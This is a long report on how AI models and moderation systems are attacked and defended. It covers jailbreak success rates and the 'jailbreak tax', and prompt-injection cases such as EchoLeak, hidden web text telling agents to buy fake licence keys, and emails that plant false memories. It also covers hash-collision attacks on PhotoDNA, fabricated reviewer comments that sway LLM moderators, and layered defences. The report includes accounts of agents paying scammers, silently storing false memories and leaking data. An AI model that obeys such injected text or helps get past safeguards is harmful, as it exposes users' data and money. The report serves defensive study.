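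Much of the success of automated search comes from repeated attempts. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Fixed prompts, tried once each, succeeded for 34% of harmful requests, while an attacking model with ten attempts succeeded for 74%. In a smaller trial, an attacker that never saw the replies still succeeded for 70 of 100 requests. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or 98% for ten attempts at 34% each. The measured 74% was lower, presumably because the model refuses some requests far more consistently than others.

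### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a few similar ones, and it may depend on the wording of a particular request. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. If someone posts one on a forum, people who could never have devised it can copy it.

A jailbreak is called universal because of the range of requests it works for, and it may work on only one model. Wei and colleagues tested a role-play prompt from a public sharing site on 32 requests, and it succeeded for 75% of them on GPT-4 and none on Claude v1.3. An attacker can also cover the full range of requests by choosing among less general methods. No single method in that study succeeded for every request, but at least one of the 28 methods worked for each request on both models.

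The strongest universal jailbreaks now come from automated search. Anthropic tested one of these, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology requests (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 2026). Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the company's safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs.

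### When the answer is no use

Even when the crossword chatbot gives an answer, it may not help the reader. The answer may be wrong, such as a seven-letter word for an eight-letter space, or too vague, such as "some kind of bird". Or a puzzle blog may already have published the full solution.

Tests differ in whether they count such replies as successes. Wei and colleagues counted any reply on the requested topic and did not score its accuracy. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse too much, grades a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. A vague reply could therefore be a successful jailbreak in one study and a refusal in the other.

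Accuracy is hard to judge for dangerous subjects. Only an expert can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and even an expert can't tell from a poor answer whether the jailbreak made it worse or the model never knew. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both difficulties by making models refuse mathematics. They trained or instructed some models to decline it, and for others they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs, which triggered the models' existing refusals. Each problem had a known answer, so they could score a jailbroken model's accuracy and compare it with the model's normal accuracy.

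The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken. It is calculated as (*B* − *J*)/*B*, where *B* is the model's normal accuracy and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken. A model whose accuracy drops from 90% to 45% has a jailbreak tax of 50%. In tests, the tax varied greatly between methods that were about equally good at getting round refusals. Many-shot prompts reduced accuracy only slightly, but some methods in which another model rewrites the request cut it by up to 92%.

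Most of those tests used versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the jailbreak tax offers less protection with stronger models. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their scores on biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the weaker models often failed to decode the question. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which leaves the question intact, lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%.

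Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a strong model's answers worse. The evidence supports that advice for questions with short answers, but all of their main tests were multiple-choice, and they reported the best score from ten ways of asking, as a determined attacker would. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task where the model had to act as an agent, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%.

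How much a model's harmful help achieves also depends on the user's skill. Talos found that novices could get a model to build malicious tools that technically worked, but couldn't fix or improve them, while skilled users built far more capable ones. Nikolić and colleagues also note that it is often unclear whether an internet search would have provided the same help. Forbidden answers may still be harmful, though. In *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (2026) reports that biology experts judged some of ChatGPT's answers to users' questions about poisons "dangerously accurate".

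Many of the harms that trust and safety teams handle don't depend on accuracy. A threatening message or a racist joke does damage whether or not it contains any facts, so the loss of accuracy known as the jailbreak tax is no reason to worry less about such content.

### Image and video generators

The same is true of pictures. A fake sexual image of a real person can hurt them as long as it looks like them, even if it has obvious errors such as extra fingers.

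Image generators also refuse differently. Many turn a description directly into a picture, without first writing any text that could contain a refusal. Their developers rely more on removing material from the training data, screening the user's description and checking the finished picture. Other products put a language model in front of the generator or build both into one system, and that model can refuse in words. A user may then have to get past the language model, the screening and the final check, though a weakness in the final check can be enough to let a harmful picture through.

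The basic coverage problem remains, because a description can avoid every forbidden word and still produce a forbidden picture. Video adds movement and sound, so a checker that looks at frames separately can miss a harm that only appears when the frames play in order. The findings on stock refusals and the jailbreak tax come from text models, and their figures don't carry over to pictures or video.

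### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and change them, so a user can weaken its refusals without having to find a clever request. Qi and colleagues retrained the chat version of Llama 2 on a small set of harmful examples. After six updates to its weights, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The retraining had most effect on the first few tokens of the model's answers, which is also where safety training had most of its effect. Even retraining for an innocent purpose can weaken refusals, so a company that adapts an open-weight model to its own product should test it again afterwards.

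People can also remove a model's refusals without retraining it. *Minionese* cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on a single pattern in a model's internal activity, and that suppressing the pattern suppresses refusals. Later work found a more complicated structure with many such patterns, but that has not made open-weight models hard to alter. Users can also get a model that someone else has already altered. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards*, describes a Californian startup that offers a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without many of its usual safeguards.

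A provider that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests and close accounts. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that a downloaded model has no such filters and that nobody can revoke access to it. A company that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model can add its own filters, and its customers can't alter the weights through the chat. But people who want unrestricted output can use another model. Talos watched one attacker abandon a model that refused and finish the job with an uncensored one. A trust and safety team may therefore face harmful material on its platform that no improvement to its own chatbot could have prevented.

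## What attacks have reached products in use?

The public record contains three grades of evidence. The first is a demonstration, in which researchers show that an attack works on a real product, usually with their own accounts and data. The second is an attempt in the wild, in which somebody planted attack text for real, whether or not any model followed it. The third is an attack with known victims.

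Most published cases of prompt injection are demonstrations or attempts, while misuse of image generators has harmed large numbers of people. This may be partly because a fake nude is obvious to the woman it depicts, while a leaked file often goes unnoticed.

### Demonstrations on real products

The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security published in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. An attacker would send an email containing instructions for the model. If the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with company documents and follow the instructions. It could then send confidential text to the attacker inside the address of an image, without the recipient clicking on anything.

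Aim got past both Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions and its filter for outside links. Aim reported the flaw in January, and before Aim published, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said the flaw had harmed no customers.

In July 2026, four teams published research on AI agents within about ten days. Only one of the four findings is a prompt injection, and one isn't an attack, although *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents them all as attacks with one underlying flaw.

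Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake a user's click in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and start one of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attack requires the user to have already installed a rogue extension that can run on Claude's website. By default, an approval box still appears before the task runs (The Hacker News, 2026), but users who have turned approvals off get no warning.

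The extension failed to check whether a click was genuine. This is an ordinary software flaw, not a case of a model mistaking data for an instruction, and Manifold reproduced it whichever Claude model the user had selected. Whether the flaw has been fixed is disputed. In May, after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, Anthropic had limited outside callers to the fixed list of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports the researchers' objection that this restricted the requests without restricting who could make them. Anthropic closed Manifold's two reports as resolved. According to TechRadar, it classed the second as informational on the grounds that only its own systems ever set the value in question. Manifold found that the faked click still worked in July, eight releases later.

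The prompt injection among the four was an email that plants a false memory in a personal assistant. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on OpenClaw, an agent that reads its owner's mail and keeps notes between conversations. They ran a real mail server and sent each agent one hostile email among harmless ones. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory without telling the user and acted on it in a later conversation.

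With GPT-5.4 as the model, 87.5% of 56 test emails met all three conditions when the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, and 75% did when the user asked it to check. The rates were lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 71.4% and 48.2%. No simple handwritten attack worked against either model. The successful emails came from a model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to write them, using a copy of a typical agent, so a casual attacker could not easily match these rates. The attacks were demonstrations and had no victims.

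This attack worked on several agents and two kinds of memory, so no product update would fix it everywhere. Users can take one easy precaution, which is to ask the agent in the original request to report what it checked and did. This cut full success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but it usually revealed the attack, so an alert user could delete the memory.

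The third finding was a poisoned open-weight model, where the danger is in the downloaded weights rather than in any text the model reads later. This is also a demonstration, in this case of supply-chain tampering. The fourth was a survey of connectors, the links that give an assistant access to services such as email. It fits none of the three grades because it describes exposure.

Other demonstrations that month fit the definition of prompt injection better. *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a digest from the security vendor Adversa AI, lists one by the security firm Intezer against Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. Text too small to see on a web page could make Kiro change its own settings and run an attacker's program on the developer's computer. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.11.130. Coding tools are a natural target because they are designed to run programs, and the same digest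 lists two prompt injection flaws in another one, Cursor, each with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

### Web pages that ask agents for money

Attackers have also planted text on the open web to try to manipulate AI agents. In mid-2026 the security company Zscaler found two live campaigns, which it describes in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

The first used a website that posed as software documentation. Text hidden from human visitors told agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the site offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. The key was worthless. The attacker had filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for coding help might find it, and had set up ten code repositories that linked to similar sites.

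Zscaler tested 26 models on the site in a sandbox with no real money, using an agent it had built that could browse and pay with no spending limit. Four of the models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Meta's Llama. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but for larger sums than the site requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human developers, so even a payment of the right amount would not prove that an agent had made it.

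The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to rank it as the official site. It didn't ask agents for a payment, and the likely harm is that an assistant would send its user to a fraudulent site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake in one of the tests, but no model did when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Zscaler's products now detect the pages, which protects only its customers.

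Zscaler calls its results evidence of "measurable real-world impact", which overstates what sandbox tests can show. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, goes further and states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's post identifies no agent outside its own tests that made a payment. A team that relied on the OECD entry would record an attempted attack as one that had victims.

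Some attempts come from businesses that would not think of themselves as attackers. Microsoft (2026) reported a growing trend of companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant favourable notes about themselves in an assistant's memory. A user who clicks one may get slanted recommendations long afterwards. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes an attempt to attack a system that reviews adverts.

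### How common is injected text?

Three published counts measure different things, and none of them measures successful attacks.

Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive with two to three billion web pages per snapshot, for known phrases. It then used Gemini to judge the intent of each match and had people review the results. *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that matches judged malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no absolute number. The archive also leaves out most social media, where strangers can post text far more easily than on somebody's website.

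Most of what Google found was crude. Many pages contained pranks, requests for AI tools to stay away, or attempts to promote a business. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though it saw the same templates on several domains and suspected shared tools.

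Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators had written four-fifths of the injections themselves.

Khodayari and colleagues then added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. More than 4,000 of these tried to protect personal information or copyright, and about 3,100 tried to expose visiting bots. The most common template asked the model for random numbers. Only 13 injections tried to steal data. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. The rate fell to about 1% or less when the input kept the page's structure. These results cover only injections containing one of 3,963 known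 phrases. A careful attacker would avoid them, so the count probably misses the most dangerous pages.

Check Point, which sells security products, measures its customers' traffic rather than the web. Check Point Research reports in its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) that detections of long malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of everything observed in May. However, the accompanying chart plots the median detection rate for long prompts, while the rate for short ones stayed broadly flat. The 1% therefore seems to be a share of long prompts, not all prompts. Check Point doesn't give the number of prompts or customers alongside the figure.

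Check Point takes the rise as a sign of indirect injection, because web pages and documents make prompts long. That is plausible, but some jailbreaks are long too, and detectors also flag harmless text. The company says these attacks are now in "routine use", citing the 15,300 injections from the study by Khodayari and colleagues. Many of those were written by website owners to turn scrapers away.

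The counts suggest that people are planting more text for models to read, that most of it is clumsy or defensive, and that a small share is criminal.

### Attacks that got past safeguards

Prompt injection has had known victims at least once. Cline, a popular coding assistant, used a Claude-based bot to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on its public project page. In a February 2026 post, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a report could steer the bot and, through several other weaknesses, expose the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Cline removed the bot but left one exposed credential working. Eight days after Khan's post, someone used it to release a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. About 4,000 people downloaded that version before Cline withdrew it and revoked the credential. They suffered little harm because OpenClaw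 is a legitimate program.

Jailbreaks have contributed to much greater harm. Check Point describes how one person used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between late 2025 and early 2026, exposing roughly 400 million records. The security firm Gambit Security investigated the case. The attacker had put a jailbreak in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of every session, so they didn't have to repeat it. The break-in was conventional, but the models made it faster. Anthropic later said it had banned the accounts involved, though this could not recover the records.

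In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft described a network it calls Storm-2139. The network's members collected login credentials that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed online, used them to reach the company's hosted image generator, and altered the service to bypass its safeguards. They then sold access to other people, with instructions for making forbidden images. The buyers produced sexual images of celebrities and others who had not consented. Microsoft withheld the victims' names to protect them.

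Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit found the operation in 2024 and sued in a Virginia court that December. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft also cut off the stolen access and strengthened its safeguards. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

A filter that refused every bad request would have stopped the images but not the account theft. Banning the account behind each image would have locked out paying customers whose worst mistake was leaving a key exposed, while the group switched to another key.

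### When the safeguard was missing

Users needed no such effort to make sexualised images with Grok around January 2026. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to public posts on the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok edit pictures other people had posted. Users began replying to women's photographs with requests to put them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results in public, often beneath the original. Some of the pictures showed children.

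This case also has known victims, including women who complained publicly after finding the images under their own posts. Journalists and researchers documented the scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group didn't examine the users' requests, so the larger figure includes an unknown number of pictures of invented or consenting adults.

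xAI's published rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people, but the product generated them in response to undisguised requests, so this was not a jailbreak. A tester with no knowledge of attacks could have found the problem by asking for what an abusive user would want.

On 9 January X limited public image generation with Grok to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make the pictures, but the pictures were no less harmful. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing for any user. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after that still obtained sexualised images of real people, which showed that the new safeguard did not always work.

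The difference affects what a team should do first. Responding to Storm-2139 required better protection of credentials, stronger filters and a lawsuit. The company behind Grok could have withheld the editing feature, or limited it to pictures a user had the right to alter, without any advance in jailbreak defence.

### Why the record is incomplete

Victims of prompt injection may never know about it. Zhang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.5 saved false memories in 98.2% of tests when a user asked it to check the inbox, but in most of them it also printed its working, which revealed the attack. Models that didn't print their working showed no sign of it. As agents print less of their working, users may notice fewer attacks even if the number stays the same. Institutional victims also miss signs of AI use. In most of the AI-assisted intrusions Check Point Research studied, the AI's role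 came to light through the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, not the victim's own detection.

Companies also choose what to publish. Only Microsoft could search Copilot's records for signs of EchoLeak, so outsiders can't check its statement that no customer was affected. Microsoft had good reason to publicise Storm-2139 because it was suing the group, but a company that quietly closes abusive accounts may leave no public record. People also disagree about what counts as "resolved", as the dispute over Claude for Chrome shows.

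Zscaler, Check Point, Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against the attacks they describe. Their findings may still be right, and Zscaler published enough detail for others to see that its evidence of losses was thin. But a vendor's detector counts what it flags among that vendor's customers, who aren't a random sample. Nobody has published the share of deployed agents that have followed a stranger's instruction.

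## How can moderation systems themselves be attacked?

An attacker can try to make an automated moderation system miss a harmful post, such as a scam, or remove an innocent one, for example to silence a critic.

Platforms may run three kinds of automated moderation. Fingerprint matching compares images with ones the platform has already banned. Trained classifiers score new posts by their resemblance to labelled examples. The newest method gives a language model the written policy and asks whether a post breaks it. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers, but that figure doesn't show how the models handle posts written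 to fool them.

Suppose a gardening forum bans adverts, and a compost seller wants to advertise there anyway.

### Fingerprints of known images

The forum could store a fingerprint of every advert it removes, so that nobody can post the same picture again. An ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if someone resizes the picture, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which should change only slightly when a picture does. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) defines a perceptual hash as a function that turns an image into a string of *k* bits. The software compares a new picture's hash with each stored one and reports a match if the distance between them is below a threshold.

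This tolerance can fail in both directions. A banned picture can look unchanged to a person while its hash moves past the threshold, and a harmless picture can have a hash close to a banned one's. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) produced both failures in PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used tool for finding known child sexual abuse images. Their attacks had success rates at or near 100% and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version in use.

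Different pictures can also match without anyone altering them. If every bit of a *k*-bit hash were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, two unrelated pictures would share a hash with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A set of *n* pictures contains about *n*²/2 pairs, so a match somewhere in the set becomes likely when *n* is around 2^(*k*/2). For Apple's 96-bit NeuralHash, that is 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found several matches after hashing only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) pictures of faces, presumably because faces have so much in common. These matches were between pictures in the researchers' own set, whereas a platform would flag an innocent photo only if it matched an entry in the platform's database.

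False matches seem rare in ordinary use. Microsoft told the European Union that it scanned over 9.6 billion images and videos on its messaging services in 2024, identified more than 26,000 as abuse material and later reversed 22 of those decisions, or fewer than one in a thousand. These figures can't include undiscovered errors or pictures altered to avoid a match.

*Double Down on Defense* (2026) tests a way to strengthen eight hashing systems by slightly altering pictures before publication. This might suit a news agency protecting its photographs, but people who make abuse images won't alter them to make them easier to detect.

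### Trained classifiers

Fingerprints can't catch an advert that nobody has posted before, but the forum could train a classifier to do so, using thousands of posts that its moderators have labelled. The classifier turns a post's words or pixels into numbers, combines them using weights learned from the examples, and outputs a score for how likely the post is to be an advert. The forum removes every post that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more adverts but also removes more legitimate posts.

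The score depends on resemblance to past examples, so the seller can lower it by making the post look more ordinary. Spammers did the same to early email filters, and a language model can now do the rewriting. *HateBench* (2025) asked GPT-3.5 for hate speech that would be hard to detect and ran the results through several classifiers. Weaker ones, such as two versions of Detoxify, could miss more of it. Stronger ones performed about as well as they had on plainer text, and one, Moderation, was about 91% accurate. The test used a hand-labelled sample of 100 texts from an old model, and newer models may write hate speech that is harder to catch.

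### Language models that read the policy

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) calls the newest method policy-as-prompt moderation. A forum using this method puts its rule on adverts into a prompt, adds the post, and asks a language model whether to "keep" or "remove" it. Software reads the verdict from the model's reply. If the forum later decides to let members recommend products, it only has to rewrite the rule, whereas a classifier would need new training examples.

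But the post is now untrusted text inside the judge's prompt. A fingerprint matcher or a classifier would process a message addressed to it as more pixels or words to score, so the compost seller gains nothing by writing one. A language model can follow the message, because it reads the policy and the post as one sequence. The seller could also avoid commands and argue that the post isn't an advert. A filter for planted instructions would probably miss that.

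Most research on manipulated model judges concerns grading answers rather than moderating posts. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), for example, tests whether 15 attack methods can mislead a judge about answers already confirmed to be poor. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 papers, reports that one attack made judges choose the attacker's answer 89% to 99% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on four tasks. An attack that searched for effective wording succeeded up to 73.8% of the time, and still succeeded about 42% of the time when all the defences in the study were combined.

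People attacking agents by hand succeeded much less often. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition that included agents working in mock content moderation dashboards, with planted text in places such as sidebars and adverts. Across all its scenarios, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Participants knew which action they had to cause, which a real attacker often wouldn't.

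### Misleading comments from reviewers

The most direct evidence on moderation comes from *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It studied a workflow in which a model gives a verdict, a human reviewer comments on it, and the model decides again. The attack was in the reviewer's comment, and the post stayed the same.

The researchers used two collections of posts labelled as hateful or normal. After each model gave its first verdict, they showed it a fabricated reviewer comment arguing for the wrong label. Some comments only disagreed, while others gave detailed reasons. The table shows accuracy on one collection, weighting hateful and normal posts equally, so random guessing would score about 50%.

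| Model | Accuracy before the comment | Accuracy after the most damaging type of comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.9% | 22.3% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 performed almost equally well before the attacks, so a test on ordinary posts would not have shown which was easier to mislead. The comments were also generally better at getting models to label harmless posts as hateful than at getting them to clear hateful ones. On the other collection, the strongest attack overall reduced the four models' accuracy on normal posts by an average of 69.7% of its starting value, compared with 23.1% for hateful posts. Llama 3.1 8B was instead more easily misled into clearing hateful posts, so a platform has to test its own model for both kinds of error.

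Simple remedies helped only partly. When the researchers asked Qwen to judge again without relying on the reviewer's comment, its accuracy rose from 22.3% to 44.3%, while Gemma's rose by about two points. Adding a second comment that supported the correct label raised accuracy on hateful posts to nearly 100%, but both models still flagged most of the normal posts. A platform that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed these false positives.

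A dishonest reviewer may have easier ways to do harm. The findings matter more if a platform also shows the model users' reports or appeals, which anyone can write. Lu and colleagues didn't test reports or appeals, and a model might give a user's argument less weight than a reviewer's.

### Adverts with hidden instructions

In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden text, written to look like official approval, that was intended to make an AI reviewer accept the advert. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported real-world attempt of its kind, and knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an advert checker in use.

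Even a low success rate could be profitable, given the number of scam adverts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million of them in 2025, 92% before anyone reported them. It removed the rest, nearly 13 million, only after a report. The figures don't show how many of those, if any, had been written to fool a model.

### Getting innocent posts and accounts removed

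Attackers may be able to get content removed without fooling any software, because anyone can file a report. Meta defines mass reporting as a coordinated effort to abuse its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly taken down, typically to silence people. Meta (2021) described a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. The network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so checking only for fake identities would not have stopped it.

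False reports can also damage the reporting system itself. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes weaponised reports, which are meant to harm a person, from poison reports, which make it harder for a platform to tell true reports from false ones. If the compost seller reported hundreds of harmless gardening posts, the forum's moderators might not reach the genuine complaint about the compost.

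An attacker can instead exploit fingerprint matching to forge evidence. Deryck and colleagues warn that someone could incriminate a person by sending them a harmless picture whose fingerprint, or hash, is close to that of an illegal one. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) reports forcing false matches in NeuralHash for about 90% of the images tested, and warns that attackers could use the method to persecute political opponents. Both studies were demonstrations with no victims.

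An attacker could also try to get an innocent picture's fingerprint into a database of banned images. StopNCII.org lets people create fingerprints of their own intimate images so platforms can find and remove copies. The picture never leaves the person's device, which protects their privacy but means a platform can't inspect it when the fingerprint arrives. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* describes using only validated fingerprints and keeping human review for reported cases.

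Even a brief removal can achieve an attacker's aim. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta blamed its automated systems, and Wallace reports that the company's explanation changed overnight. Meta didn't attribute the suspension to false reports, but an opponent who caused one at such a moment would lose little if Meta reversed it that evening.

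### What limits the damage

A fixed output format limits what a hijacked moderation model can do. If the forum's software accepts only "keep" or "remove", a planted instruction can't make the model send an email or publish private data, but it can still change the verdict. Lu and colleagues told their models to answer with a single word, and the false comments still changed many of the answers.

A moderation system's verdict does less harm if it can't take effect without a second check. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, describes Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos for abuse images. Apple would have kept the database of fingerprints secret, tested each match with a second, different hash, and then had a person look at it. A forged picture would have had to get past all of these safeguards. Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security, so there are no results from actual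 use.

Wallace reports that Meta promised Brazil's electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. This limits how long a mistake lasts, but two hours can matter on the eve of an election. Prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied with the court's rulings.

Using several different detectors has better experimental support. Al Masoud and colleagues report that attacks evaded single defences 32% to 67% of the time, while committees of seven different models cut success to as little as 10% to 19%. Committees cost more to run, and the tests covered judges in general, not moderation on a live platform. The voting rule also matters, because an attacker who fools just one model can get an innocent post removed if one vote is enough, or keep an advert up if removal has to be unanimous.

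Human review of samples can reveal errors that nobody has complained about. At Microsoft, trained analysts check the images behind fingerprints supplied by other organisations, and human reviewers oversee measures of both over-blocking and under-blocking in the Bing search engine. Measurement can also pick up a sudden fault. Meta's published error data include a brief period in late 2025 when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

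Overall averages can hide a targeted attack. Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People produced hundreds of billions of items in that time, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. The figure also doesn't show what share of removals were mistakes. A random sample of posts would probably miss an attack on a few activists, so reviewers would be more likely to find one by checking accounts that suddenly receive many reports.

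Appeals help only when someone knows about a mistake and wants it corrected. A suspended activist may appeal, but a compost seller whose advert was wrongly approved won't. Even people with good reason to appeal may not reach a human. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reports that wrongly banned users could often appeal only to more AI. A second model may repeat the first one's error, and if it reads the user's argument, a dishonest user can try to mislead it too. Meta announced in March 2026 that its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, would for the first time examine its approach to disabling accounts.

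## How well do the available defences hold?

No published defence stops every jailbreak or prompt injection, but the strongest ones have made attacks much slower and more expensive. Companies usually combine several layers: the model's training, instructions in the system prompt, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, limits on what an agent can do, human approval for risky actions, and sanctions against abusive accounts. An attack that gets past one layer may still fail at another. Every layer also has a drawback, which may be extra computing, delay or honest users being turned away.

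Suppose a hotel chain runs an assistant that reads guests' messages, looks up bookings and issues refunds. It must never tell anyone which room another guest is in.

### Safety training and the system prompt

The hotel gets the first layer, safety training, from the company that made the model. Training stops most people who just ask for something forbidden, but it does much less against people who have prepared an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of Anthropic's Claude models, without further protection, refused only 14% of automated jailbreak attempts.

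Buying a more capable model doesn't reliably protect against attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. The Institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. A capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it can't read.

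The system prompt is the easiest layer to change. The hotel can add a rule about room numbers in a minute, and the rule adds a few tokens to each request. But McCauley and colleagues found that even a detailed warning gave only a modest improvement on average, and hardly any for one model.

The system prompt is also a poor place for secrets. Anthropic doesn't count a technique that makes Claude reveal its system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes those prompts itself. The hotel should assume that a guest will eventually read its prompt, and should keep discount codes out of it. It can protect room numbers better by having the booking software withhold them from the assistant, which then can't reveal them.

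### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A safety classifier makes a jailbreak harder because the attacker has to fool two models with the same text. The text must be clear enough for the main model to answer the request without being flagged by the classifier.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote example requests and answers for both kinds of topic. The team used software to translate and paraphrase the examples and add known jailbreak styles, then trained the classifiers on the results. The permitted topics matter as much as the forbidden ones because they teach the classifiers not to block all of chemistry. If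 a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

One classifier read the user's request. Another scored the answer after every token, so it could stop the model halfway through a sentence.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success exploited the surrounding software, which could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

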